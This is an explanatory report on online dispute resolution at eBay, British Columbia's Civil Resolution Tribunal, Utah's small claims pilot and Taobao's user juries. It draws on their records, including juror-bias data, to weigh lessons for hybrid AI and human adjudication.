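# Lessons from online dispute resolution for hybrid AI and human adjudication

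## What are online dispute resolution and hybrid adjudication?

Online dispute resolution (ODR) means settling a dispute through a website or app, by negotiation, mediation or a decision imposed on the parties. No definition is universally accepted. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts model laws and rules for cross-border commerce, chose a very broad one in 2016. According to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The UNCITRAL Technical Notes on Online Dispute Resolution*, it covers any mechanism for resolving disputes through electronic communications and similar technology, including ombudsmen and complaints boards.

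An adjudicator decides a dispute for the parties, and can be a judge, an arbitrator, a jury or an AI model. In hybrid adjudication, an AI system and one or more humans shape the decision. The legal scholar Tim Wu wrote about such systems in *Will Artificial Intelligence Eat the Law?*, a 2019 essay on how Twitter and Facebook policed hate speech. He thought software was a long way from displacing human courts, and that mixtures of machines and people were the predictable future of legal adjudication.

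ODR platforms serve quite different purposes. UNCITRAL's *Submission from the Inclusive Global Legal Innovation Platform on Online Dispute Resolution* (2026) distinguishes services that exist only to resolve disputes from the complaint systems inside marketplaces and social networks. In these complaint systems, the operator takes an active part, the disputes are small and very numerous, and the procedure may be as simple as an automated recommendation or a decision by other users. Arbitration and mediation institutions also run platforms, mostly to move their documents and hearings online while the procedure stays much as it was. Juries of ordinary users come largely from the marketplaces, while the AI systems that draft formal decisions come from arbitration institutions. Any comparison between the two has to allow for that difference in setting.

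### Three ways to end a dispute

Suppose a buyer pays $80 on a marketplace for a jacket listed as wool. She is sure the jacket that arrives is polyester. The seller replies that the listing promised only a "wool feel" and refuses a refund.

If a buyer and seller exchange messages until the seller offers $40 back and the buyer accepts, they have negotiated. Nobody else took part, though software may have carried the offers.

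If they get stuck and a third person helps them agree on a figure, that is mediation, which UNCITRAL's *Draft Guidelines on Mediation* describe as a form of assisted negotiation. The mediator can suggest $40 and explain why it is sensible, but UNCITRAL's (2002) model law on conciliation, a term that there includes mediation, gives the mediator no authority to impose a solution.

In adjudication, somebody does have that authority. *Crowd-judging on Two-sided Platforms*, by Kwan, Yang and Zhang, describes how this works on Taobao, a large Chinese marketplace. A buyer in roughly this position can escalate the case and choose whether the company's customer service or a crowd jury decides it. The jury is a group of users who volunteer to decide disputes by vote. If the majority sides with the buyer, the seller has to pay.

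So the test is whether the parties can reject the answer, and software can make this hard to judge. An automated message that proposes a $40 refund is mediation as long as both sides are free to ignore it. But if the marketplace is holding the buyer's $80 and will divide it as the message proposes unless someone objects within two days, the message is much closer to a decision, whatever the marketplace calls it.

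Many systems use the three in sequence. UNCITRAL's working group on ODR planned a procedure that would start with negotiation, move to a settlement stage with a neutral third person, and end in arbitration. Governments agreed on the first two stages but not on whether arbitration should bind consumers, because national laws differ on whether a consumer can validly agree to arbitrate before a dispute exists. They considered two tracks, one ending in a binding decision and the other in a recommendation, but could not agree on that either. After six years of work, UNCITRAL adopted non-binding notes that leave the nature of the final stage open, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog.

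### Arbitration, awards and the courts

Arbitration is adjudication by a private person whose power comes from the parties' agreement, often a clause in a contract they made long before the dispute. The arbitrator's binding decision is called an award.

Courts can enforce an arbitration award if the losing party ignores it. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 9—Arbitration* (2024), a party has a year to ask a court to confirm the award if the parties' agreement provides for confirmation. The court "must" confirm the award unless it finds one of a short list of defects. A confirmed award has the same force as a court judgment.

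A court can set aside or correct an arbitration award on only a few grounds, and a plain mistake about the law is not one of them. It can set an award aside for corruption, fraud or undue means; for evident partiality in an arbitrator; for misconduct, such as refusing to hear material evidence; or because the arbitrators exceeded their powers. It can also correct an obvious miscalculation and a few similar slips.

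Hall Street, a landlord, and Mattel, its tenant, were disputing who should pay to clean up a polluted site, and their arbitration agreement required the court to overturn any award that rested on an error of law. The trial judge did so. In *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008), which FindLaw reproduces, the US Supreme Court held that parties cannot add by contract to the statute's list of grounds for overturning an award. "'Fraud' and a mistake of law are not cut from the same cloth," Justice Souter wrote for the majority. He also worried that full review would make arbitration a mere prelude to a lawsuit. Justice Stevens, dissenting, thought the Court was refusing to honour a reasonable bargain. The ruling covers only the Act's fast-track review, and the majority left open other routes into court, such as state law.

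If the jacket buyer's case went to arbitration in the United States and the arbitrator misread consumer law, she would probably have to accept the result. But she would have good grounds to challenge it if the arbitrator turned out to be the seller's business partner.

Courts that will not correct an arbitrator's mistakes may still object to how an award was made. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports an apparently novel Canadian ruling that set aside an award for overreliance on AI. UNCITRAL's experts also report doubts about whether courts could enforce a purely automated decision under the New York Convention, the main treaty on enforcing foreign awards. They point to Article 5 of UNCITRAL's model law on automated contracting, which deliberately avoids the word "decision". The law's official guide explains that this is because an automated system has no independent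 will and only generates the outcome of a process that a human decision-maker deployed. An arbitration body that wants enforceable awards therefore has a legal reason to keep having a human sign them, whether or not the human improves their quality.

Most marketplace rulings are never tested against these rules. The experts describe such rulings as largely not legally binding, but a marketplace that controls the payment or the seller's account can often enforce its ruling without going to court.

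### Repeat players and one-shot parties

The buyer may never have another dispute on the site, but the seller will have one every week if it ships thousands of jackets a month. In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), Galanter called these two kinds of party "one-shotters" and "repeat players". A one-shotter, or one-shot party, goes to court only occasionally, like someone injured in a car accident, while a repeat player has many similar cases over time, like the insurance company on the other side. A student selling her old coat is as much a one-shot party as the person who buys it. Galanter saw the distinction as a continuum, and size alone does not determine a party's place on it. His ideal repeat player expects more cases, has little at stake in any one of them, and has the resources to pursue its long-run interests.

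Repeat players have some obvious advantages: they write the standard contract, build up expertise and get to know the people who run the forum. A less obvious one, which Galanter described, is that they expect to be back, so they can settle the cases likely to produce an unfavourable rule and fight the ones likely to produce a good one. A one-shot party just wants her $80 and has no reason to care about the next case. Galanter argued that precedents should therefore come to favour repeat players over the years, even if every judge is perfectly fair. This was conjecture, reasoned from the parties' incentives, but it matters more for AI than the obvious advantages do, because past decisions are the kind of data people use to train models.

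### How humans shape a model that decides

Human judgment can get into a model in three main ways, and a developer can use all of them on the same system.

The simplest method is to imitate past decisions. For each case in the archive, the training program gives the model the case papers, compares the model's output with what the human adjudicator wrote, and adjusts the model's internal settings slightly so that its next attempt comes closer. The method needs no new input from the adjudicators, which keeps its cost low. But the model picks up whatever patterns the archive contains, and the procedure does not separate sound legal reasoning from a habit of believing sellers. The model also can't learn this way from disputes that the parties settled, because they left no decision to imitate.

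Alternatively, experts can prepare examples for training. An experienced arbitrator might review jacket-type disputes and mark which fact should decide each one, whether a given piece of reasoning is sound, and what the right result is. Each mark is a label, a human judgment attached to a case or draft for a model to learn from. AAA-ICDR (2025), a large American arbitration body, combined both methods in an AI arbitrator that learned from more than 1,500 construction awards and then from expert-labelled examples. Both methods train the model towards answers that humans have supplied, but with labels, someone chose the cases and considered the answers with training in mind. How much this helps depends on the quality of the labels, and *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the quality and variety of annotated data can be uneven.

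The remaining method uses preferences. The expert reads two draft decisions on the same dispute and picks the better one, which is usually quicker than writing one herself. Developers use many such choices by her and her colleagues to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which draft the experts would prefer. In essence, this training pushes the score of the chosen draft above that of the rejected one. The model that decides cases then produces new drafts, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the deciding model to produce drafts that score well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, describes the usual order, which is to train the model to follow instructions, build the reward model, and then optimise against it.

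Developers do this because human attention is limited. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the reward model stands in for people so that they need to give feedback less often, and that developers can update it later with new human choices. But in this last stage the deciding model is trained to satisfy a prediction of what the experts would have liked. Where that prediction is wrong, training pushes the model towards the error as strongly as it would towards the truth.

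Panel feedback includes the corrections, labels and preferences that experts or jurors give on a model's decisions and that developers then use to train the model.

### Where the humans stand

Humans can have at least four roles in a hybrid system, one of which is training. The roles differ mainly in which cases the human sees.

People who supply training labels do their work before the dispute exists. They have some influence over every later case but see none of them, so nobody is there to notice if the buyer's listing contains a phrase that no labeller considered.

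In one arrangement, used in AAA-ICDR's *AI Arbitrator*, the model drafts a decision in every case, and a human reads it, changes it if necessary and takes responsibility for it. In principle, this is the strongest safeguard of the four, but it is vulnerable to anchoring, in which the draft sways the reviewer's judgment. Someone who would have found for the buyer without a draft may well accept a competent draft for the seller. This arrangement is also the most expensive, because the human workload grows with every case.

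Humans can instead review only the decisions that parties appeal. This saves effort, but the reviewers then see only disputes in which a party was unhappy, knew they could appeal and thought it worth the trouble. Perhaps hardly anyone would appeal over an $80 jacket. If developers later train the model on the appeal rulings, they will have selective labels, which exist only for some cases and so misrepresent the rest.

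An auditor checks a sample of finished cases, whether or not anyone complained. If the sample is random, the auditor can estimate how often the system goes wrong and for whom, which is not possible from appeals alone. The audit does little for a buyer whose case is outside the sample, unless the operator reopens similar cases. UNCITRAL's experts have proposed that platforms be open to audit, publish the results, and disclose how control is divided between human decision-makers and automated tools.

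One person may fill several of these roles. A reviewer who corrects a draft also supplies a training label, perhaps without giving it much thought, if the developer saves the correction and uses it for training.

### From a jury's faults to a model's

Some faults of human juries can be measured. Kwan and colleagues found that on Taobao, jurors who were sellers were about 10 percent more likely than buyers to vote for the seller. This in-group bias, the tendency to favour one's own group, changed the outcome of no more than 2 percent of cases in their simulations. They also warned that a larger crowd does not necessarily help, because it evens out individual quirks but may amplify a bias that most members share.

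Such a jury's mistakes affect only the cases it hears, and the next case goes to other people, who may lean differently. A model that has learned from the jury decides every case, and it may repeat the same fault in all of them. This report examines the record of ODR for evidence of whether that happens and which of the remedies that worked for juries would also work for the model.

The fault could even grow on the way. Imagine a thousand close disputes like the one about the jacket, so similar that a model cannot tell them apart, and a jury of mostly buyers that finds for the buyer in 550 of them. A model that always gives the likeliest verdict will find for the buyer in all thousand. The jury had a slight lean, and the model has a rule. (A model that drew its verdicts at random in the jury's proportions would keep the lean at 55 percent, at the cost of deciding identical cases differently.)

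A jury's bias could also shrink in the model. A developer can take one dispute, change the details that mark a party as a big seller or a first-time buyer, and run the model on both versions as often as necessary, which nobody can do with a hundred thousand volunteers. If the test reveals a bias, one correction might remove it from every case. The idea that a model repeats its jury's faults in every case is therefore a hypothesis, which researchers can test by giving the jury and the model the same new cases and comparing the direction and size of their biases.

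## What happened when companies and courts moved disputes online?

eBay had disputes from its first months in 1995, and an employee stepped in to deal with them. In a 1999 pilot, eBay put a link on an obscure help page to the online ombuds centre of Ethan Katsh, a professor at the University of Massachusetts, and cases flooded in. A start-up called SquareTrade grew out of the pilot and mediated several million disputes over the ratings that buyers and sellers gave each other. As an outsider, it could not handle many of the other disputes, so in 2003 eBay took the work in-house and hired Colin Rule to run it at eBay and its payment company, PayPal. Much of the published record on the system comes from Rule, who left in 2011 and then ran Modria, a company that sold online dispute resolution.

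### eBay and PayPal

*Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System* (Rule, 2017) describes a three-stage process used by eBay and PayPal. The buyer first used a series of forms to identify the problem, such as an item that had not arrived, differed from the listing, or was broken, counterfeit or the wrong colour. Buyer and seller then exchanged messages, and if that failed, eBay and PayPal decided the case. Either side could move the case to the next stage without the other's consent. Rule's team wanted this because a seller who already has the money has an incentive to stall.

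Some of the design was meant to keep the exchange civil. Rule's team had noticed that the first message set the tone for the rest, and that buyers, who were usually the angry party, wrote bad first messages. So the software wrote the buyer's opening complaint from the forms, and the seller was the first who could write freely. The team also renamed the "fraud alert" an "Item Not Received" dispute.

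By 2014 an eBay buyer had 30 days from the delivery date to contact the seller, and could escalate the case if three business days of messages didn't resolve it. eBay promised a ruling within 48 hours after that. A buyer could win at most the price plus the original shipping. *eBay's De Facto Low Value High Volume Resolution Process* (Del Duca, Rule and Rimpfel, 2014) gives the example of a phone whose faulty battery burns down part of the buyer's home. eBay would refund the phone but not pay for the damage to the home.

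Sellers complained mostly about auction winners who never paid, and software handled these complaints. The buyer received a notice and could pay, show that he had already paid, or ask to cancel. If he didn't respond, or if his answer did not satisfy the seller, the seller could put a strike on his account, and eBay suspended buyers who collected too many strikes too quickly. A buyer could appeal, and eBay granted every first appeal automatically, without telling buyers it did so. According to Rule, 98 percent of appeals were first appeals, so staff read only the remaining 2 percent.

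In 2014, Del Duca and colleagues put eBay's total at over 60 million disputes a year, without citing an independent count. Rule had published the same number before and used it again in 2017. But according to their 2014 article, sales were growing by about 13 percent a year and disputes were growing with them, which should have pushed the total past 100 million in five years. PYMNTS's *A People's Court For Cyber Disputes* adds that 90 percent of the cases needed no human. A National Center for State Courts press release, *NCSC's evaluation shows potential for Utah's ODR project* (2020), applies both numbers to online retailers in general. Both appear to come from eBay and are best read as a rough order of magnitude from around 2010.

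The makeup of the 60 million disputes matters more than the exact total. Del Duca and colleagues report that the unpaid-item process alone handled tens of millions of cases a year. (The figure in Rule's later article is only "millions", a large gap for two accounts that share an author.) In those cases the seller still had the goods and stood to lose only eBay's fee, usually 1 or 2 percent of the price. So a large share of the most famous number in ODR may be disputes over a dollar or two, in which software recorded that a buyer had not paid. Recording non-payment is useful, but it is poor evidence that software can settle disputed facts, such as whether a jacket is wool.

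### Do buyers who lose come back?

Rule's executives wanted to know how much money dispute resolution was worth, and he had a database of every click and purchase on the site. *Quantifying the Economic Benefits of Effective Redress* (Rule, 2013) describes how his team used it to take several hundred thousand buyers active in one month and divide each buyer's spending in the three months afterwards by their spending in the three months before. The team then compared buyers who had filed a dispute that month with those who had not.

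Buyers without a dispute went on to spend about 108 percent of what they had spent before, and buyers with one spent about 114 percent. Buyers who won also spent 114 percent, and those who settled amicably with the seller spent 117 percent. Buyers who lost increased their spending less than winners did, but still more than buyers without a dispute. Everyone on the team had expected winners to spend more and losers to spend less. The only buyers who spent less than those without a dispute were the ones whose cases lasted more than six weeks, fewer than 1 percent of the accounts. Rule concluded that buyers would rather lose quickly than wait.

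Some executives joked that eBay should give every new customer a dispute, but disputes may not have caused the increase in spending. Rule calls the analysis a backward-looking A/B test, but nobody assigned buyers to have disputes, or to win or lose them. People who are starting to shop more on a site will also run into more problems there, and their spending would have risen anyway. The increase was much larger after a buyer's first dispute, as one would expect if many of these buyers were newcomers still getting into the habit of shopping there. Rule prefers the explanation that buyers learn to trust the site through their first dispute. One finding fits his explanation better. The increase disappeared among buyers who took their complaint to their credit card company instead, though those buyers may have trusted eBay less to begin with.

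The six-week result has the same problem, since the slow cases were probably also the nasty ones. Still, delay could plausibly drive people away when $80 is at stake.

### British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal

A public tribunal cannot choose its users or close their accounts. The Civil Resolution Tribunal opened in 2016 as Canada's first online tribunal. It decides small claims up to $5,000, condominium disputes of any size, many car accident claims, and some other matters, including intimate images shared without consent.

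The procedure resembles eBay's but involves more people. A free online questionnaire, the Solution Explorer, provides legal information and letter templates. Anyone who still wants to make a claim files it online, and the two sides can negotiate on a private platform. If they don't settle, a case manager tries to help them reach an agreement. If that fails, a tribunal member decides the case, usually based on written submissions, and the winner can enforce the decision like a court order.

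The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report* (2025) records 8,806 new claims in the year to March 2025, 13 percent more than the year before. The tribunal closed 6,928. Its average case took 277 days, up from 150 two years earlier, which it attributes to rising volumes and a tight budget. Open cases rose from 1,972 in March 2022 to 8,044 in March 2025, and monthly figures the tribunal published in 2026 add up to nearly 9,900. A staff strike in autumn 2025 probably made the backlog worse. Moving disputes online evidently does little to speed them up if people still have to read them and there are too few staff. Each closed case cost the tribunal about $2,100, and users' fees covered around 4 percent of its spending.

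Participation seems to have improved. When a respondent ignores a claim, the claimant can ask for a default decision, in which the tribunal generally assumes that the respondent is liable. Default and non-compliance decisions fell from 39 percent of small claims in 2018/19 to 22 percent in 2024/25. In the 2026 monthly report, however, they made up 190 of 548 closed small claims, more than the 104 that a member decided on the merits, even though the tribunal works hard to encourage participation. That month may not be representative.

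In the tribunal's 2024/25 user survey, 80 percent of those who answered felt that it had treated them fairly, but only 51 percent thought it had handled their dispute in good time. About 4 percent of those invited replied, and 71 percent of those who replied were applicants, who had chosen to bring a case. The tribunal also sends invitations while it is preparing a case for a final decision, so some people may have rated its fairness before they knew whether they had won.

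A party who thinks a decision is wrong can ask the province's Supreme Court to review it, which happened 33 times in 2024/25. In one condominium case, the tribunal had ordered an owner to reverse unauthorised alterations. The court sent the case back, partly because the tribunal should have realised from the evidence that a previous owner had made some of them, and partly because it had not properly considered whether it needed to hear the witnesses speak, a mistake that is especially likely in a written online procedure. In another case, the tribunal decided that an inflatable hot tub on a roof terrace was "patio furniture". A judge upheld the decision, but the Court of Appeal disagreed.

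### Utah's small claims pilot

In September 2018 Utah began sending small claims through a website where the parties could chat with each other and a facilitator before any hearing. The Utah Supreme Court said in *Standing Order No. 13* (2018) that it believed this would increase participation. The goals for the evaluation, as listed by the Canadian dispute resolution institute ADRIC, included reducing default rates and equalising the burden on first-time and repeat parties.

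The usual plaintiff in Utah's online program was a payday lender. The Markup's *Payday Lenders Are Big Winners in Utah’s Chatroom Justice Program* (2022), an investigation by a technology newsroom, describes Samantha Thompson, who fell behind on a loan when her husband lost his job. Her summons gave no hearing date. A warning to register within 14 days, at a case-sensitive web address 55 characters long, appeared in the middle of the third of its five pages, and she missed it. Four weeks later she learned that she owed the lender $671.42 plus $324 in court fees, and that the court had ordered the money taken from her wages. The lender had already filed 363 cases in that court under the new system.

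The site's long web address was a known problem. *The Utah Online Dispute Resolution Platform* (Butler, Mauet and colleagues, 2020) describes tests in which low-income volunteers in Arizona tried the site on their own phones. None of the four people in a practice run managed to type the address, so the researchers shortened it for the real test to save time. The tests involved only sixteen people in all, but that was enough to show that the address was too hard to type. Utah's courts took about a year and a half to shorten it and add a scannable code. Court data in the same report showed that only 36 percent of defendants ever logged in, while just 23 users had formally opted out. When both sides joined, half of the cases ended without a settlement or a voluntary dismissal.

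The National Center for State Courts, which supports American courts with research and training, evaluated the pilot in 2020. According to its announcement, most cases finished five weeks sooner, fewer needed a hearing in person, and people often logged on outside court hours. The announcement gives no default rate, although reducing defaults was the first goal listed. The State Justice Institute's *Utah Pilots ODR in Select Courts for Small Claims Caseload* reports that the centre also provided technical assistance, so the evaluators were not complete outsiders.

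The Markup found that defaults in West Valley City rose from about 43 percent of cases in the two years before the court moved disputes online to 59 percent in the two and a half years after. That comes to 603 more default judgments than the old rate would have produced. Nearly all the increase came from companies' claims, where defaults rose from 46 to 62 percent. When an individual sued, the rate stayed at about one in five.

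It is unclear whether the website caused this. In Orem, the only other court with enough data, defaults fell slightly under the same system, from 51 to 46 percent. Neither comparison has a control group, and the later period in both includes the pandemic. The confusing summons is an obvious possible cause, but it should also have confused people sued by individuals. Perhaps someone in a dispute with a neighbour has other ways of finding out about the case. The results suggest that the pilot did not reliably reduce defaults and may have increased them where lenders filed most of the cases. A judge who oversaw the West Valley City court said of the goal of reducing defaults, "We have not achieved that yet."

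The rise in defaults could account for some of the five weeks that Utah saved, because a case ends very quickly when the defendant never appears. The Markup found dozens of cases in which lenders asked for judgment as soon as the 14 days were up.

### The European Union's platform

The EU built a platform for consumers across Europe but gave it almost no power. A shopper could file a complaint against an online trader in another country, which the platform would forward. If both sides then agreed on an approved dispute body, that body took the case. EcommerceBytes reported that from January 2016, online sellers in Europe had to link to the platform.

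The law required traders to advertise the platform but let them ignore the complaints that came through it. Few traders answered, and a complaint could not proceed without an answer. The EU closed the platform in July 2025 because it was little used.

### Money, narrow claims and the duty to answer

The four systems have different users and purposes, and nobody has tested the effect of changing one feature at a time. Still, the EU's failure suggests that a system needs a way to end a case when the other side doesn't respond. At eBay the buyer could escalate, and in British Columbia and Utah the claimant could ask for a decision by default.

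The effect of a duty to respond depends on who bears it. When an eBay buyer complained about a jacket, the seller had to respond, and the seller knew the site and had an account to protect. In Utah, the duty fell on people like Thompson, who did not know the site existed, while the lender on the other side had used it hundreds of times. Much the same rule therefore protected the inexperienced party on eBay and harmed her in Utah. Utah's rule also favored plaintiffs. According to guidance from the Utah Courts, if the defendant does not register or ask for an exemption, the plaintiff can seek judgment for the full claim. If a registered plaintiff goes quiet for ten days, the defendant can ask for a dismissal, but the plaintiff can sue again. The Markup found no other place where failing to register could lead straight to a default judgment. Elsewhere, using the site was voluntary or the case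 went to an ordinary hearing.

Rulings were more useful to winners when the body that issued them controlled the money. eBay and PayPal could refund a buyer without going to court, whereas the British Columbia tribunal leaves winners to enforce its rulings themselves, a common complaint in its surveys. But strong enforcement applies to bad outcomes as well as good ones, as in Utah, where courts could garnish a debtor's wages.

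Handling a narrow class of disputes similarly has both benefits and risks. eBay could automate so much because it asked only a few questions and limited the remedy to the purchase price. The tribunal in British Columbia instead added new kinds of case to a common process, until an internal review found it inefficient and "one size fits all" in places. The tribunal is now organising its staff by type of dispute. Utah's caseload was also narrow in practice, with five payday lenders filing 83 percent of the cases in West Valley City. Chris Peterson, a law professor who studies debt collection in the state, told The Markup that a more efficient system lowers the cost of each extra claim and so attracts more use by high-interest lenders.

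### Fast, settled and satisfied, but was it right?

None of the usual measures of success shows whether the decisions were correct. A settlement rate counts a debtor who negotiates a fair payment plan the same as one who pays a debt she never owed because she is afraid of court. It may also include cases that never settled. The tribunal in British Columbia reports that 54 percent of its cases ended by consent or withdrawal, but in the monthly figures from 2026, small claims included 232 withdrawals and only 22 recorded agreements. Many people withdraw because they have settled privately, but others presumably give up. The tribunal similarly reports that only a quarter of uses of its Solution Explorer led to a claim, "suggesting many people were able to resolve their disputes independently", but this is a guess because the tool is anonymous.

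Satisfaction is a weaker measure of dispute resolution than it seems. Rule's account is the most credible because he had every reason to like a high score. At eBay, he writes, people who won were satisfied and people who lost were not. The company could also raise the score by paying more claims. Users who threatened to leave for good were back two days later, shopping more than before.

He therefore preferred to track what people bought. This is a sensible guide for a business, but it is even less useful as a test of justice. If buyers spend more after losing as well as after winning, their spending can't show whether they should have lost. This measure also leaves out sellers. EcommerceBytes reported in 2015 that sellers thought eBay took the buyer's side in claims about damaged goods, and Rule's figures can't confirm or refute that.

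To check whether decisions were correct, someone would have to draw a random sample of finished cases, give the papers to experienced adjudicators who do not know the result, and see how often they reach the same one. They would also have to measure how often those adjudicators agree with each other, because in a case like the hot tub, two courts can read the same bylaw differently. None of the eBay, British Columbia or Utah figures above comes from such a test.

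Past decisions can mislead a model trained on them if they don't reflect the merits of the dispute. Most of the judgments in West Valley City record that a defendant did not appear, which is not evidence that the lender was right. A model trained on them would learn to rule for lenders. The first appeals that eBay granted automatically would be equally bad training labels, because each records that a strike was wrong even though no person had reviewed it.

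## How well do volunteer juries of users decide?

eBay also tried handing disputes to its users. In October 2008, eBay India opened a community court for sellers who thought a buyer had left them unfair negative feedback. If 11 of the 21 jurors agreed with the seller, eBay removed the feedback. The court closed in 2011, and Lin (2025), in *Self-Regulatory ODR in China's e-Commerce Market*, mainly blames a shortage of jurors. eBay chose them by invitation, and only from members with six months on the site, a trading record and a 97 percent feedback score. Sellers complained on eBay's forum that cases failed because too few jurors voted, and that those who did vote favoured buyers.

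Alibaba's marketplace Taobao opened its own jury in December 2012 and easily found volunteers. The jurors at first heard appeals from sellers whom Taobao had penalised for breaking its rules, and from June 2013 they also heard disputes between buyers and sellers. About 575,000 people had served by early 2014, according to *How Taobao Is Crowdsourcing Justice in Online Shopping Disputes*, an article on Alibaba's news site, Alizila.

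Alizila presents the jury as a way to relieve customer service, where about 400 people handled complaints. A former employee who had designed the jury gave a different reason to the political economist Lizhi Liu, who reports it in *You Be the Judge*. Many disputes were hard for Taobao to decide alone, and the company thought the process would be fairer if users took part. So the jury was partly meant to make the results easier to accept, which it did not do well among sellers.

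### How Taobao's jury worked

Taobao changed the rules several times. Between 2016 and 2018, according to Kwan and colleagues, a juror needed a year's membership and a good credit history, and had to pass an exam for each category of case.

If the jacket buyer chose the jury, she and the seller would submit their evidence, and Taobao would hide their identities. Taobao shuffled waiting cases into batches, sent each batch to a random set of jurors, and varied the order of the cases for each juror. This made it hard for a seller's friends to get onto the seller's case. Jurors voted without seeing each other's votes and could learn the result the next time they logged in.

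The first side to reach a fixed number of votes won. At the start of the period that number was 16, so a panel had between 16 and 31 members. Taobao cut it to 7 in August 2016, because it wanted to send the jury more cases, and went back to 16 in January 2018. (The main text of the article dates the cut to August 2017, but its case counts fit only the earlier date.)

Jurors earned ten experience points per transaction dispute and rose through eight levels as they collected them. Alizila adds that the most active could direct some of Taobao's donations to charity. Jurors earned the points however they voted, so they had no reason to guess what the others would say, unlike the jurors whom some blockchain projects later paid in tokens. This work can be seen as community service or as free labour. For *Regulation by users*, Qiu and Luo (2026) interviewed volunteers who police content on Douyin,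 the Chinese sister app of TikTok. The volunteers saw themselves as custodians of the site, while Qiu and Luo saw them as doing small tasks for a system coordinated by algorithms.

A small group of users cast most of the jury votes on Taobao. The median juror in the data voted in three cases, while the busiest 1 percent cast more than 70 percent of the votes. At least half of all votes came from people who had voted in more than 10,000 cases. The jacket buyer's panel would probably have consisted largely of dedicated hobbyists rather than a cross-section of shoppers.

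Half of all cases ended within 73 minutes of reaching the jury, whereas Taobao's staff usually took three or four days. The median was 40 minutes when a side needed 7 votes and 22 hours when it needed 16. Most of the extra time passed before anyone had voted, according to the detailed timings in Kwan and colleagues, so the difference is weaker evidence for small panels than it looks. In the 16-vote periods, the median wait for a first vote was 13 hours, and the voting itself then took about three. Kwan and colleagues attribute the wait mostly to the way Taobao released cases.

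### Buyers and sellers in the same case

Sellers' main complaint was that most jurors were buyers and would side with other buyers. Kwan and colleagues tested this on all 618,329 transaction disputes that the jury decided from June 2016 to February 2018 (the paper's introduction gives "more than 630,000"). In these disputes, 155,520 jurors cast 6.2 million votes. About 80 percent of the jurors were buyers, and they cast 85 percent of the votes.

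It would not be enough to compare how often buyers and sellers on the jury voted for the seller, because the two groups might have seen different cases. Random assignment largely deals with that, but jurors could skip a case. Taobao's managers said that this was rare and that they suspended people who did it persistently, but Taobao kept no record of skipped cases. So the authors compared jurors within the same case. In simplified form, their model is:

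vote = β × seller + juror's characteristics + case effect + error

The vote is 100 if the juror sided with the seller and 0 otherwise, and "seller" is 1 for jurors who sell on Taobao and 0 for buyers. The case effect is a separate number for every dispute. In the jacket case it would cover the photos, the wording of the listing and which side was right, since these are the same for every juror on the panel. β is the remaining difference between the votes of seller jurors and buyer jurors looking at the same evidence.

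The estimate of β is 4.07, which means seller jurors voted for the seller about 4 percentage points more often than buyer jurors did. About 40 percent of all votes went to sellers, so the 10 percent in the article's abstract is a relative difference. The standard error is 1.1, so any difference from 2 to 6 points is plausible.

Kwan and colleagues call the difference in-group bias, but strictly speaking it shows only that buyers and sellers disagree. Sellers may know things about listings and couriers that buyers don't, or vice versa. The evidence for bias is when the difference grew and when it shrank.

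### Close cases, lost cases and beginners

If jurors lean towards their own side, they should do so most when the evidence is unclear. No descriptions of the disputes were available, so the study used the first votes to identify close cases. A case counted as close if the first three jurors split two to one. The gap was then measured only among the fourth to seventh jurors, because using the same votes for both steps would have made the test circular. It was 3.3 points in clear cases and 4.5 in close ones. A similar test on the larger panels gave 4.9 and 7.1.

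Losing also made jurors more partisan on average. Suppose a buyer votes in ten cases, sides with the seller in four, and finds on her next visit that sellers won six, so her own side did worse than she thought it should. After a discrepancy of that size, the gap between buyer and seller jurors was about 6 points wider, an increase larger than the average gap itself. Losing may not have caused all of this increase, because a juror going through a partisan phase will both disagree with the majority today and vote for her own side tomorrow. But the effect remained after controlling for each juror's previous votes, which makes that explanation less likely. Jury designers should therefore be cautious about showing jurors the outcomes of cases they voted on.

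Experience made the most difference. Among jurors with no points, sellers were 23 percentage points more likely than buyers to vote for the seller. Among jurors with 133,547 points, the gap was about 1.3 percentage points.

The paper calls that second number the median level of experience, but it is the median across votes. The median juror had about 141 points of experience. By the paper's formula, in which the gap shrinks with the logarithm of experience, buyers and sellers at that level would still be about 14 points apart. So the typical volunteer still had this bias, even though the typical vote was nearly free of it.

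The study followed the same people over time, because the gap might have narrowed only through biased jurors getting bored and leaving. The gap still narrowed as these people gained experience, but the estimate is much less precise, and in the 7-vote period it is statistically significant only when people who took part on only a few days are excluded. The proposed explanation is that jurors learn the job and come to understand the other group by reading both sides' evidence.

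A less flattering possibility is that the gap closed largely because sellers adopted the view that most jurors already held. Sellers voted for buyers more often as they gained experience, while buyers hardly changed and, if anything, shifted in the same direction.

Experienced jurors also agreed with the majority more often, with agreement about 8 points higher at the median vote's level of experience than at no experience. Kwan and colleagues interpret this as a sign of better judgment, since nobody rewarded agreement. They may be right, but jurors saw the outcomes, and those whose votes had matched them more often were more likely to keep taking part. The loss of dissenters would raise agreement whether or not jurors' judgment improved.

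### How many verdicts did the gap change?

A small difference in votes may not change many verdicts. If the jacket buyer wins by seven votes to one, a single partisan vote among her seven doesn't affect the outcome.

The paper estimated the effect by simulating 500 days, with 1,000 cases a day and about 35,000 jurors at the start. As in the real data, experienced jurors answered sooner, took more cases and were less likely to quit. Each simulated vote followed the pattern found in the real votes.

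They still did not know how an unbiased juror would vote, so they compared three versions of the panel: jurors as they were, everybody voting like a buyer, and everybody voting like a seller. If buyers are neutral, the sellers' bias changed 0.3 percent of outcomes. If sellers are neutral, the buyers' bias changed 2.17 percent, which is the source of the abstract's "no more than 2%". If both groups are slightly biased, the true figure is probably between the two. The effect is small because experienced jurors cast most of the votes and most disputes were not close. In about half of the simulated cases, the first five jurors were unanimous. With more close disputes in the mix, the higher figure rose to 3.1 percent.

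The authors then changed the rules of the simulated jury.

| Rule | Outcomes changed if only buyers are biased | Outcomes changed if only sellers are biased |
|---|---|---|
| First side to 7 votes wins | 2.17% | 0.31% |
| First side to 16 votes wins | 1.79% | 0.30% |
| Close cases go to experienced jurors | 1.28% | 0.09% |
| The same, and clear cases go to beginners | 1.31% | 0.11% |
| Beginners cast the first five votes | 3.35% | 0.34% |
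| Twice as many new recruits | 2.54% | 0.36% |

More than doubling the number of votes per case helped surprisingly little. Experienced jurors tend to vote first, so the extra votes come from beginners, who are more biased. Recruiting harder backfired because it also brought in more beginners.

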